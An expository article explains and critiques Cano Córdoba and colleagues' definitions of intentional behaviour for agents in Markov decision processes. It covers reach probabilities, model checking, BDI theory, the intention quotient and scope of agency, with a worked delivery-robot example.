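# Defining intentional and non-intentional behaviour of agents in Markov decision processes

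## Agents, events and probabilities in a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment partly ruled by chance. Engineers mostly use these models to find good courses of action or to check before deployment that a system will behave safely. The models can also help assess, after an agent has acted and some event has followed, whether the agent's behaviour was directed at that event. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, proposed what they believe to be the first method for assessing this directly from an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. The method compares the probability of the event under that policy with the highest and lowest probabilities possible under other policies. Cano Córdoba (2025) revised the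 definitions in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues use the running example of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian crossing the road. The car's control program may have been steering toward the pedestrian. Its designers may have carelessly failed to account for pedestrians. Or the program may have done everything it could to avoid the collision, but the road was too slippery for the brakes to work. A witness might see the same thing in all three cases. They argue that the difference matters for liability, since it seems reasonable to hold a manufacturer to a stricter standard if its product aims at harm than if it causes harm through negligence or bad luck. They add that engineers often cannot verify such software in advance, so an inquiry has to begin after the harm.

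Belief-desire-intention agents, an older design from symbolic AI, derive each decision from explicit lists of their beliefs, desires and commitments. An investigator who suspects such an agent of aiming at a collision can look for that aim in the lists. A policy produced by machine learning has no such lists. Reinforcement learning, for instance, adjusts a program by trial and error until its actions earn high reward. The result is a mapping from situations to actions, often spread over millions of numerical weights. The reward function is a poor substitute for a list of aims, because training may have stopped early or rewarded several things at once. An investigator can still examine what the policy does in each situation, how likely this made an event such as a collision, and how likely the event would have been under different behaviour. A Markov decision process gives all three a precise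 definition.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a transition function that gives, for each state s and each action a available in s, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. For each state and available action, these probabilities add up to 1. Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe a state as "one way the world can exist". In the collision case, a state would include the positions of the car and pedestrian, the car's speed, the condition of the road, and whether a parked truck blocks the view. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state must include anything from the past that still matters.

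Only the agent chooses in this model. The pedestrian also makes decisions, but the MDP represents them as probabilities, just as it represents a skid. Cano Córdoba defends this simplification by arguing that other people's deliberate choices and random events look alike to the agent, provided that the model's probabilities are accurate.

In an invented example, a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a room that contains a vase. In the starting state s0, it can go *wide*, keeping its distance from the vase, which then breaks with probability 0.1, or go *near*, which always takes it to a state s1 beside the vase. In s1, it can go *slow*, which breaks the vase with probability 0.2, or *fast*, which breaks it with probability 0.8. Every route delivers the parcel, so the model has two end states, "delivered, vase broken" and "delivered, vase intact". The robot stays in whichever end state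 it reaches.

A policy gives the agent's action in every state, or its probabilities of taking each action. The simplest kind is deterministic and memoryless, which means it assigns one fixed action to each state, whatever happened before. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' definitions assume this kind. The robot has four such policies, since it has two choices in s0 and two in s1. Under a randomised policy, the robot might choose between its two actions in s1 with equal probability. Under a policy with memory, it might go slow only if it has broken something earlier in the day.

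Once the policy is fixed, no choice remains, only chance. The MDP collapses into a Markov chain, a model in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states. For a policy π that takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

A trace is a sequence of states that the system visits, such as the run-up to an accident. It is valid if each step is possible under some action. A trace records one course of events, whereas a policy also covers states that the agent never entered. Suppose the robot produces the trace s0, s1, "delivered, vase broken". The robot went near the vase, but it could have been moving fast, or moving slowly with bad luck. An investigator can tell which from the policy, but not from the trace alone.

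### The event and its probability

The event under analysis is represented by a target set T, which contains every state in which the event has happened. Modellers usually label states, for example as "collision", and define T as the states with a given label or combination of labels. For the robot, T contains only the state "delivered, vase broken". If the event were instead "the parcel arrives", T would contain both end states.

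The reach probability P_π(s) is the probability that the system, started in s and run under policy π, ever enters T. It is the sum of the probabilities of all finite traces that run from s to their first state in T, where the probability of a trace is the product of its transition probabilities. Another version counts only traces that enter T within k steps, but the definitions of intentional behaviour use the version that has no step limit.

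Two further quantities come from varying the policy. P_max(s) is the highest reach probability that any policy achieves from s, and P_min(s) is the lowest. For the vase, the four deterministic memoryless policies give these values:

| Policy (in s0, in s1) | Vase breaks, from s0 | Vase breaks, from s1 |
|---|---|---|
| wide, slow | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| wide, fast | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| near, slow | 0.2 | 0.2 |
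| near, fast | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **P_max** | **0.8** | **0.8** |
| **P_min** | **0.1** | **0.2** |

A robot that always goes wide never reaches s1, but its policy still includes an instruction for that state. The last column of the second row shows the number that would result if somebody placed the robot in s1.

Neither randomising nor using memory widens the range, because memoryless deterministic policies are enough to achieve the optimal probability of reaching a target (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*). For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin in both states breaks the vase with probability ½ · 0.1 + ½ · (½ · 0.2 + ½ · 0.8) = 0.3, which lies between the extremes. For the other target set, the arrival of the parcel, every entry in the table would be 1, so P_max and P_min would be equal.

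### How to compute reach probabilities

For a fixed policy the calculation comes down to a system of linear equations, with one unknown x_s for each state. States in T get the value 1. States from which no sequence of transitions leads to T get the value 0, and a simple search through the graph of the model finds them. Each remaining state gets an equation stating that its value is the average of its successors' values, weighted by probability:

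x_s = Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) · x_s′.

For the policy "near, fast" this gives x_s1 = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8 and then x_s0 = x_s1 = 0.8. The equations are most useful for models with loops, because a loop produces infinitely many traces, which cannot all be listed. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a small grid in which a robot that tries to move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays put. If its policy is to keep trying, then x = 0.6 · y + 0.4 · x, where x is the value of the robot's current square and y is the value of the square to the east. This simplifies to x = y, so the failed attempts take time but do not change the chance of eventually getting there. Loops are also the reason that states of value 0 need separate treatment, since a state that only ever leads back to itself has the equation x = x, which any number satisfies.

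P_max and P_min are harder, because the policy is now an unknown as well. Trying every policy is hopeless for all but toy models: 100 states with three actions each allow 3^100 deterministic memoryless policies, a number with 48 digits. The way out is that the best value of a state depends only on the best values of its successors. For states outside T that can reach it,

P_max(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · P_max(s′),

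and P_min satisfies the same equation with a minimum in place of the maximum.

Value iteration solves such equations by starting with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others, substituting these values into the right-hand side, and repeating with the results. In the robot example, the first round for P_max gives s1 the value max(0.2, 0.8) = 0.8. It gives s0 the value max(0.1, 0) = 0.1, since the old value of s1 was still 0. The second round raises s0 to max(0.1, 0.8) = 0.8, and after that nothing changes. For P_min, the first round gives s1 the value 0.2 and s0 the value 0. The second round leaves s1 at 0.2 and raises s0 to 0.1.

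In a model with loops, the values may keep approaching the answer without ever reaching it, so the program needs a stopping rule. It usually stops when a round changes the values by less than some tolerance, but a small change does not guarantee that they are close to the answer. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes a remedy, interval iteration, which adds a second sequence of values that decreases from above, so that the true probability always lies between the two.

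Linear programming instead finds the smallest numbers x_s that are at least as large as the weighted average for every available action. For the robot, the constraints are x_s0 ≥ 0.1, x_s0 ≥ x_s1, x_s1 ≥ 0.2 and x_s1 ≥ 0.8, and the smallest solution is 0.8 for both states. Computing P_min reverses the inequalities and takes the largest solution, which is 0.1 for s0 and 0.2 for s1. Here too, states whose value is 0 are first set aside. A third method, policy iteration, starts from an arbitrary policy, solves its linear equations, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until no switch helps.

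P_max and P_min are usually said to take polynomial time to compute because linear programming can find them in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the MDP. Value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time in the worst case, according to Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. Even so, after running the algorithms on three sets of benchmarks, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend a form of value iteration as a sensible default.

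The greater practical obstacle is the size of the model, because every variable added to the description of a state multiplies the number of states. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. A version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, and the full game, with four of each and a longer path for the raven, has about 22,500. That is still small for current software. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their definitions on a traffic model with about 120,000 states, and a query on it generally takes less than a second.

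### Model checkers

Analysts seldom program these calculations themselves. They usually use a probabilistic model checker, a tool that takes a description of an MDP and a formal query and returns the probability. Two widely used ones are PRISM, on which Kwiatkowska and colleagues base their survey, and Storm, the subject of the tutorial by Volk and colleagues. In both, for example, the query `Pmax=? [F "collision"]` returns the highest probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching a state labelled "collision". Cano Córdoba and colleagues used TEMPEST, an extension of Storm from Graz University of Technology, for their traffic study. *TEMPEST* (2021) presents it chiefly as a tool for building shields, components that monitor a running system and correct actions that would violate a specification.

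The Storm tutorial calculates two of the three probabilities needed to investigate an agent's intentions. Volk and colleagues first compute a policy that maximises the probability of winning the orchard game, which is 0.63. They then fix that policy and find that it picks all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77. The highest probability any policy can achieve for that event is 0.91. A third query would give the lowest.

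The reliability of such figures depends on numerical precision and on the model. Storm's default tolerance is one in a million, but when Volk and colleagues loosen it to 0.1, the reported chance of winning drops from 0.63 to 0.58. An error of 0.05 is harmless if P_max and P_min are far apart, but matters much more if they differ by 0.1. Errors in the model can have larger effects. Replacing the fair die with one whose faces may each have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 leaves the best achievable chance of winning anywhere between 0.43 and 0.80. According to the tutorial, this small change to the die matters much more in that game than how the players play. The probability that a car's brakes fail to stop it on a wet road is surely harder to estimate than the odds of a die.

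### Policies with memory and policies inside neural networks

Real control software is rarely a table with one action per state. Policies with memory are relatively easy to handle. If a policy can be in one of μ internal modes (say, "pedestrian seen recently" and "not seen recently"), one can treat each pair of state and mode as a state of a larger model and solve the same linear equations there. According to Cano Córdoba, this takes μ times as much computation as the memoryless case. P_max and P_min don't need to be recalculated, because memory cannot raise the maximum or lower the minimum.

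If the agent randomises and its probabilities are unknown, the analyst must estimate them by putting it in the same state many times and counting its actions. If the agent is a neural network, its inputs are camera images or long lists of measurements, but the MDP has discrete states. The analyst must therefore translate each relevant state into an input and record the resulting action in the policy table. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say this would require a sample-efficient method, at least for the parts of the state space that matter, but they do not supply one. The main driving agent in their traffic study was written by hand for the study, so they did not try this step.

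Statistical model checking estimates the reach probability without the table. The analyst runs the agent in a simulator many times and uses the share of runs that enter the target set as the estimate. Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention it as a less demanding and less precise alternative to exact calculation. By Hoeffding's inequality, at most about 18,450 independent runs are needed to be within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence, and ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many. The method is attractive because this number does not depend on how many states the model has. However, each run has to end, so the simulator needs either a deadline or a way to recognise that the event can no longer happen.

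Simulating the agent yields only the agent's own reach probability. Finding P_max and P_min takes a search over policies, normally with known transition probabilities. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers algorithms that lack those probabilities, so they cannot use the equation for P_max directly and have to learn about the model from sampled runs. Even when the model is complete, the standard calculation lets the best policy react to everything in the state, including a pedestrian the agent cannot see behind a truck. Restricting the policy to what the agent's sensors register turns the model into a partially observable MDP. Volk and colleagues note that the verification problem for such models is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, so tools compute upper and lower bounds instead. In a variant of the orchard game where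 somebody has secretly taken fruit beforehand, the bounds happen to be tight, and the best chance of winning falls only from 0.666 to 0.660.

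## Intention as choosing the policy most likely to reach a set of states

To judge whether a car was aiming at a collision, an investigator needs to know both how likely its policy was to lead to one and what a policy aimed at a collision would look like. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat an intention as a set of states that the agent is committed to reaching. They reason that an agent with such an intention and perfect knowledge of its environment must follow a policy that makes reaching those states as likely as possible. The idea simplifies older work on human planning and on the design of software agents.

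### Plans, commitment and sets of states

As Cano Córdoba recounts, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished in 1957 between intending to do something in the future, the intention with which somebody acts, and acting intentionally. For example, a person may intend to repaint the kitchen next summer, buy a brush with the intention of repainting it, and intentionally paint a wall.

Research on artificial agents draws most on another philosopher, Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. They are partial because they can leave details undecided. For example, someone who has decided to repaint next summer may not have chosen a colour. In Bratman's theory, an intention has three roles. It requires the agent to work out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting options, and leads the agent to check whether an attempt has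 worked and try again if not. A mere desire has none of these roles, since people can want incompatible things.

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), formalize this kind of commitment in logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. In a weaker version, the agent may also drop the goal when it believes that another specified condition holds. Cohen and Levesque define intentions in terms of persistent goals, so intentions reduce to beliefs and goals over time.

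Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, rejected this reduction and gave intentions the same standing as beliefs and goals. Their logic represents each possible world as a tree with one past and a branching future, where the branches are the agent's options. One set of trees represents what the agent believes possible, a second contains only the futures it wants, and a third contains only those it has committed to attempting. The agent intends whatever is true in every tree of the third set.

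Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, showed how to obtain such trees from an ordinary decision tree, which mixes choices with chance events. They split the tree at each chance event into one copy per outcome. The delivery robot has three uncertain moves (wide, slow and fast), each of which may or may not break the vase, so its decision tree becomes eight trees that contain only choices. A rule such as maximising expected utility then selects the best course of action, which becomes the agent's intention. Rao and Georgeff stored this intention because rethinking it at every step takes too long. In air traffic control, one of their applications, the wind may change while the system is still calculating. However, a system that never rethinks its intention may follow a plan that no longer works.

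Cano Córdoba and colleagues cite the 1995 paper for the idea that an intention is a set of states. In that paper, however, intentions are courses of action, and a set of states specifies only where the agent ends up. If an intention is just a set of states, a traveller who intends to reach the airport by train has the same intention as one who intends to go by taxi. Some simplification of this kind may be unavoidable. Cano Córdoba notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems, call the attempt to find a formal definition of intention "the road to hell", and that researchers have not agreed on one.

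### From plans to policies

Simari and Parsons (2006) link intentions to MDPs in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*. They use "intention" for a state that the agent has committed to bringing about, and "i-plan" for a sequence of actions meant to reach that state. An i-plan *obeys* a policy if both prescribe the same action in every state that the agent expects to pass through.

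Simari and Parsons compare an agent that forms intentions and plans with one that follows an optimal policy, meaning a policy with the highest expected reward. When each action has only one possible outcome, the planning agent's plans follow the optimal policy if it always picks the most rewarding intention and the most rewarding plan for it, provided that both agents break ties in the same way. When outcomes are uncertain, the same result holds if the agent chooses both its intention and its plan to maximise expected utility. The result also extends to agents that cannot tell which state they are in, if each probability distribution over states is treated as a state.

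These proofs work because both agents act optimally, and the optimal choice is unique apart from ties. A plan need not agree with a suboptimal policy, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues, citing a 2011 work by the same two authors, say that the mapping does not apply to agents with such policies.

Simari and Parsons describe a procedure that runs on any policy. It follows the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely outcome, until it reaches a state whose value is a local maximum, and it returns that state as the intention. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward only for delivering the parcel. Under the policy "near, fast", the most likely path ends in "delivered, vase broken", so the procedure would return that state as the intention, even though the robot may only be trying to deliver quickly. Under "near, slow", it would return "delivered, vase intact".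 The procedure identifies a state the policy is likely to reach, but it does not measure how effective the policy is at reaching it.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 when it first enters the target set T and nothing otherwise, with no penalty for delay. Its expected reward is then its reach probability, and its highest possible expected reward is P_max. An optimal policy is usually defined as one whose value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy (see, for example, *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, 2013). Applied to this reward, that definition gives the condition that Cano Córdoba and colleagues use.

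### The definition under perfect information

An agent has perfect information if it knows everything that the MDP contains, including the current state and all transition probabilities. For such an agent, Cano Córdoba and colleagues state that if T is an intention of the agent with policy π, then

P_π(s) = P_max(s) for every state s.

The maximum may be restricted to a chosen class of policies. Attaining it in every state is necessary, but not sufficient, for an agent to have the intention.

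Their formal definition of evidence uses the same equation but applies it to a single state. An agent shows *evidence of intentional behaviour* towards T in a state s if P_π(s) = P_max(s), and *evidence of non-intentional behaviour* in s otherwise.

The two tests can give different results. Let T be the broken vase. The robot with the policy "near, fast" attains the maximum probability of 0.8 in both s0 and s1, and it passes trivially in the two end states. The robot with the policy "wide, fast" breaks the vase with probability 0.1 from s0, far below the maximum, so it does not have the intention. But its probability in s1 is 0.8, so it shows evidence of intending to break the vase in a state that its policy never leads it to.

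If the comparison includes all policies, it is possible to say exactly how far the tests differ. Suppose that π passes in a state s outside T. Then

P_max(s) = P_π(s) = Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) · P_π(s′) ≤ Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) · P_max(s′) ≤ P_max(s).

The first inequality holds because no policy exceeds the maximum in any successor state, and the second because the action π takes cannot be better than the best action. Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, both inequalities must be equalities. Therefore π also attains the maximum in every successor state it enters with positive probability. Repeating the argument extends this to every state the agent might visit before reaching T.

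An agent that passes in its starting state thus also passes in every state it could reach from there without entering T. Requiring it to pass in every state adds only those states in which someone else would have to place it.

In his thesis, Cano Córdoba replaces "if" with "if and only if". An agent now has the intention whenever its policy attains the maximum in every state, however it came by that policy. Agents therefore have a great many intentions. For example, the robot with the policy "near, fast" intends to break the vase, to deliver the parcel, and to be in some state or other, because it attains the maximum for all three target sets.

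This stronger claim fits poorly with the rest of the thesis chapter, where Cano Córdoba writes that a random agent might behave like an intentional one by chance, and that he can claim only evidence of intention because he does not model the agent's beliefs. He does assume that the agent is "optimally implemented" and fully informed, which excludes a lucky random agent but not an agent built optimally for some other purpose that also happens to maximise the chance of reaching T. The one-way condition in the 2023 paper is easier to defend. The thesis does improve on that paper in its definition for a single state, which no longer counts every shortfall as evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

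### Too strict and too loose

Suppose the delivery robot gains a third option in s1, *full speed*, which breaks the vase with probability 0.81. P_max rises to 0.81 in s0 and s1, so the robot that goes near and fast is now below the maximum in both states, with a probability of 0.80. Under the 2023 definition, it shows evidence of non-intentional behaviour, just like a robot that goes wide and breaks the vase with probability 0.1. A small numerical error in value iteration could also reverse the result, because the definition tests for exact equality.

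Real agents that pursue an event will usually fall short of the maximum. Cano Córdoba gives three reasons:

- Training may end before the policy has become optimal.
- The agent may have learned to balance the event against other goals.
- The agent may have trained in a model that differs from the one used to analyse it. Its training model might contain slightly wrong probabilities, or it might be continuous where the analyst's model is divided into discrete states.

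Even the main driving agent in the traffic study, which was programmed to hit a pedestrian whenever an opportunity arose, does not reach the maximum throughout.

An agent whose only reward is 1 for reaching T can also choose a policy that is much less likely to reach T than the best one. Reinforcement learning commonly discounts later rewards, for example by 10% per step. A policy that is certain to reach T after 20 steps is then worth 0.9^20, or about 0.12. A gamble that reaches T in one step with probability 0.5, and never reaches it otherwise, is worth 0.45. An agent trained to optimality on this reward takes the gamble, which is only half as likely to reach T as the certain policy.

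The definition is too loose where the choice of policy makes no difference. If P_max equals P_min, every policy attains the maximum, so all four of the original delivery robots meet the definition of intending the parcel to arrive. Likewise, if a road is so icy that neither braking nor steering changes the chance of a collision, a car that is braking as hard as it can meets the definition of intending to collide. Events that have become impossible cause the same problem. In the state "delivered, vase intact", the vase can no longer break, so the policy's probability and the maximum are both 0, and every robot shows evidence of intending to break it.

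The every-state condition removes some of these cases. The car on the ice does not intend to collide if, in some earlier state on a dry road, it slowed down when accelerating would have made a collision more likely. But the condition does not exclude events that are inevitable from every state, so under the "if and only if" version every agent intends them. Rao and Georgeff give the eventual end of the world as an example of an inevitable event. In their logic, an agent can believe that such an event is inevitable without intending it, because commitments are represented separately from beliefs.

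Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with two numbers, one for how close the policy comes to the maximum and one for how much the choice of policy matters.

### What is left of commitment

Cano Córdoba and colleagues call commitment a central element of intention, but say that they do not model reconsideration over time. MDP policies leave little room for reconsideration, because a policy already contains an action for every state and the agent has nothing to rethink. Rao and Georgeff's agents, by contrast, store intentions because they lack the resources to rethink at every step. A policy can display the last of Bratman's three roles for intention, trying again after failure, as when a robot keeps trying to move east until it succeeds. The other two roles concern how an agent deliberates, and agents that deliberate quite differently may end up with the same policy.

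The definition also has an odd consequence when an agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent does everything it can to reach T until noon, then turns to something else although T is still reachable. If the state includes the time of day, the agent fails the test at noon. By the argument above, it also fails in every earlier state from which it might have got to noon without reaching T. The definition therefore implies that it never had the intention, whereas most people would say that it had the intention in the morning and gave it up. Rao and Georgeff allow for this case by distinguishing a *single-minded* agent, which drops a commitment only when its beliefs change, from an *open-minded* one, which may also drop it because its desires change. An agent that gives up once T has become impossible can still satisfy the perfect-information definition, but one that stops wanting T cannot. Simari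 and Parsons meet a similar difficulty, since a policy built from an agent's current plans is a "snapshot" that may no longer be valid if the agent switches intentions.

The reach probability has no deadline, however, so delay alone does not lower it. An agent that waits a thousand steps before setting out does as well as one that leaves at once, provided that waiting does not reduce its chances of reaching the set.

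Cano Córdoba adds a definition of commitment along a trace, modelled loosely on Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. It uses the intention quotient, the position of the agent's reach probability on a scale from P_min (0) to P_max (1). An agent is committed to T along a trace s_1, …, s_n if there is some step k from which its intention quotient stays at or above a threshold δ_I in every state where

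P_max > δ_B and P_min < 1 − δ_B.

The threshold δ_I is fairly high and δ_B is close to zero. The first inequality means that T is still feasible, and the second that T is not yet practically guaranteed. Both are proxies for the agent's beliefs about these two things. The agent may therefore give up when T becomes too unlikely and attend to other things when T is almost certain.

The definition is too easy to satisfy because k can be any step, including the last. If the trace ends in T, then P_min is 1 in the final state, so the second inequality is false there and the definition requires nothing of the agent. With k = n, every agent therefore counts as committed along every trace that ends in T, including a driver who braked throughout. To exclude that driver, the definition would have to require a k early enough that the agent could still affect the outcome.

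## The intention quotient and the scope of agency

Two numbers replace the yes-or-no test. The *intention quotient* measures how close the agent comes to maximising the probability of the event, and the *scope of agency* measures how much the choice of policy could have changed that probability. On a poster about the work, Cano Córdoba and colleagues reduce the idea to two conditions: the agent nearly maximises the probability of the event, and it could have behaved otherwise.

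### How far an intentional agent may fall short

The quotient can detect an aim only if agents that pursue an event get close to the maximum. Cano Córdoba asserts that they do, even when they fall short of it because of unfinished training, competing goals or a training model that differs from the analyst's. The delivery robot example suggests that how close they get depends on why they fall short.

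Suppose someone trains the robot to break the vase. If training ends while the robot still goes slow one time in ten, it breaks the vase with probability 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.8.

If a faulty training model differs from the analyst's model only in how coarsely it divides up the states, Cano Córdoba expects the agent to keep its overall behaviour but lose some detail. Small errors in the probabilities would not change what the robot does, because going fast is much more likely to break the vase than going slow. But if the training model wrongly gave going slow the higher probability of breaking the vase, the robot would go slow and break the vase with probability 0.2.

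Competing goals can keep an agent's reach probability far below the maximum even when the agent is perfectly trained and informed. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for breaking the vase and a penalty of 0.7 for going fast, because this drains its battery. On average, going near and fast is then worth 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, going wide is also worth 0.1, and going near and slow is worth 0.2. The robot therefore goes near and slow, and only because this makes the vase more likely to break. Its reach probability of 0.2 is still close to the minimum of 0.1, so a measure of closeness to the maximum will miss this aim.

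The 2023 paper listed different reasons, all of them limits on what the agent can know or compute: imprecise sensors, a partial view of the environment, coarse abstractions, inaccurate models of other agents and too few resources to work out the best policy. Cano Córdoba and colleagues left conflicting intentions to future work. The thesis adds competing goals to the list but keeps the same formula, although an agent can trade one goal against another without being uncertain about anything.

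### Quotient and scope at a single state

The scope of agency at a state s is

σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s),

and the intention quotient of a policy π at s is

ρ_π(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s)).

Both formulas take P_max and P_min over a comparison class of policies, which the analyst may restrict. If π belongs to that class, the quotient lies between 0 and 1. The scope describes the agent's situation and does not depend on π, so a reckless driver and a careful one have the same scope in the same state. Cano Córdoba usually calls the scope "agency". An agent with a scope of 1 can guarantee the event or rule it out, while one with a scope of 0 cannot change the event's probability.

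Rearranging the second formula gives another way to read the quotient:

P_π(s) = ρ_π(s) · P_max(s) + (1 − ρ_π(s)) · P_min(s).

An agent with a quotient of 0.75 is thus as likely to reach the target set as one that chooses a policy at random at the start, with probability 0.75 of choosing the best policy for reaching the set and 0.25 of choosing the worst. The quotient is not the probability that the agent intends the event.

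The equality test is too strict, and the quotient corrects this. In the example with the full-speed option, the policy "near, fast" and the robot that goes wide both failed the equality test, but in s0 the policy "near, fast" has a quotient of (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.81 − 0.10), or about 0.99, while the robot that goes wide has a quotient of 0.

### Three verdicts

To turn the quotient into a verdict, Cano Córdoba and colleagues choose a lower threshold δ_L and an upper threshold δ_U. In a state s, the agent shows

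- evidence of intentional behaviour if ρ_π(s) ≥ δ_U,
- evidence of non-intentional behaviour if ρ_π(s) ≤ δ_L,
- not enough evidence for either if the quotient lies in between.

In their traffic study, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75.

These verdicts for single states take no account of the size of the scope of agency. Suppose that on an icy road the best driving leads to a collision with probability 0.970 and the worst with probability 0.972. A car whose policy gives 0.9718 has a quotient of 0.9, which counts as evidence that it intends to collide, although no driver could have done much better. The verdict is also sensitive to small errors in the probability. If the car's true probability were 0.9708, which is only 0.001 lower, its quotient would be 0.4. If P_max and P_min are equal, the quotient is 0/0, which is undefined.

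Cano Córdoba and colleagues recognise that a small scope cannot support a claim about intention, but only their definitions for traces reflect this. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba drops the verdicts for single states under uncertainty and warns that a high quotient in one state may have other explanations.

### From states to traces

For a trace τ of n states s_1, …, s_n, the scope of agency is the ordinary average

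σ(τ) = (1/n) · Σ_i σ(s_i),

and the intention quotient is an average weighted by scope:

ρ_π(τ) = Σ_i σ(s_i) · ρ_π(s_i) / Σ_i σ(s_i).

The weights give most influence to the states in which the agent's choices mattered most. Suppose a trace has two states. In the first, P_min is 0.50, P_max is 0.51, and the agent is at the bottom of that range, so its quotient is 0. In the second, P_min is 0.1, P_max is 0.9, and the agent is at the top, so its quotient is 1. The plain average of the two quotients is 0.5, while the weighted average is 0.8 / 0.81, or about 0.99.

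The formula can be simplified. By the definition of the quotient, σ(s) · ρ_π(s) = P_π(s) − P_min(s) in every state where the scope is positive. Substituting this into the weighted average gives

ρ_π(τ) = Σ_i (P_π(s_i) − P_min(s_i)) / Σ_i (P_max(s_i) − P_min(s_i)).

In a chart of the three probabilities along the trace, the quotient of the trace is roughly the area between the agent's line and the lowest line, divided by the area between the highest and lowest lines. The simplified formula also handles states of zero scope. P_π, P_max and P_min are equal in such a state, so it adds 0 to both sums, whereas the original formula would multiply zero by the undefined value 0/0. If every state on the trace has zero scope, the quotient of the trace is still undefined, but the verdict is defined because it also depends on the scope.

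The verdicts for a trace τ use a third threshold, δ_σ, for the average scope σ(τ). If σ(τ) ≥ δ_σ, the agent shows evidence of intentional behaviour along τ when ρ_π(τ) ≥ δ_U, and of non-intentional behaviour when ρ_π(τ) ≤ δ_L. In all other cases there is not enough evidence, because the average scope is too small or the quotient falls between δ_L and δ_U.

In the traffic study, δ_σ is 0.5. Cano Córdoba calls the three values "reasonable arbitrary choices" and says that real inquiries should adapt them to the case, ideally with everyone involved agreeing beforehand. He compares them to legal standards of proof, which typically require proof beyond a reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction but often only a preponderance of the evidence for a civil judgment. The comparison is loose because legal standards concern how sure a court must be of a claim, whereas the quotient measures how effective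 a policy is at producing an event.

The same averages apply to any set of states. Besides traces, Cano Córdoba suggests "balls", which contain all states within a certain distance of the target set. An analyst studying how a car behaves towards walls could use a ball to leave out states with no wall nearby, which also keeps the model small.

### The vase example

Suppose the delivery robot has produced the trace s0, s1, "delivered, vase broken". In s0, P_min is 0.1 and P_max is 0.8, so the scope is 0.7. In s1, P_min is 0.2 and P_max is 0.8, so the scope is 0.6. This trace could have come from a robot that always goes fast in s1, one that always goes slow in s1, or one that tosses a fair coin to choose its speed. The coin-tossing robot breaks the vase with probability ½ · 0.2 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.5 from either state.

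For the moment, take only the two states in which the robot has a choice. The denominator of the simplified formula is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 for all three robots. The numerators are

- near, fast: (0.8 − 0.1) + (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.3,
- near, coin toss: (0.5 − 0.1) + (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.7,
- near, slow: (0.2 − 0.1) + (0.2 − 0.2) = 0.1.

The average scope is 1.3 / 2 = 0.65, which is above 0.5, so the quotient decides the verdict:

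| Policy | Quotient in s0 | Quotient in s1 | Quotient for both | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near, fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | intentional behaviour |
| near, coin toss | 0.571 | 0.5 | 0.538 | neither (not enough) |
| near, slow | 0.143 | 0 | 0.077 | non-intentional behaviour |

These verdicts seem sensible when nothing else is known about the robots. However, the robot that wants the vase broken but is penalised for speed also follows "near, slow", so it too would show evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

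### Where the trace begins and ends

The trace under investigation includes a final state in the target set, because the event has happened. That state has scope 0, since P_max and P_min are both 1 once the vase is broken. Including it doesn't change the quotient, but it lowers the average scope from 1.3 / 2 = 0.65 to 1.3 / 3 = 0.433. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so all three robots now receive the verdict "not enough evidence", even though they and their situation haven't changed. Previously, only the coin-tossing robot received that verdict.

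The effect is strongest for short traces. Suppose an agent with complete control over an event brings it about with a single action. The trace has two states, one with scope 1 and one with scope 0, so the average is 0.5. If the agent's control were even slightly less than complete, the average would fall below a threshold of 0.5, and the analyst could draw no conclusion. Averaging only over states outside the target set would avoid this.

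Where the trace starts also affects whether there is enough scope for a verdict. Suppose the recording begins one step earlier, in a state where the robot can only roll forward to s0. The robot has no choice there, but its scope is 0.7, the same as in s0, because scope includes all the choices still to come. With the final state included, the extra step raises the average to (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, which just meets the threshold for a verdict.

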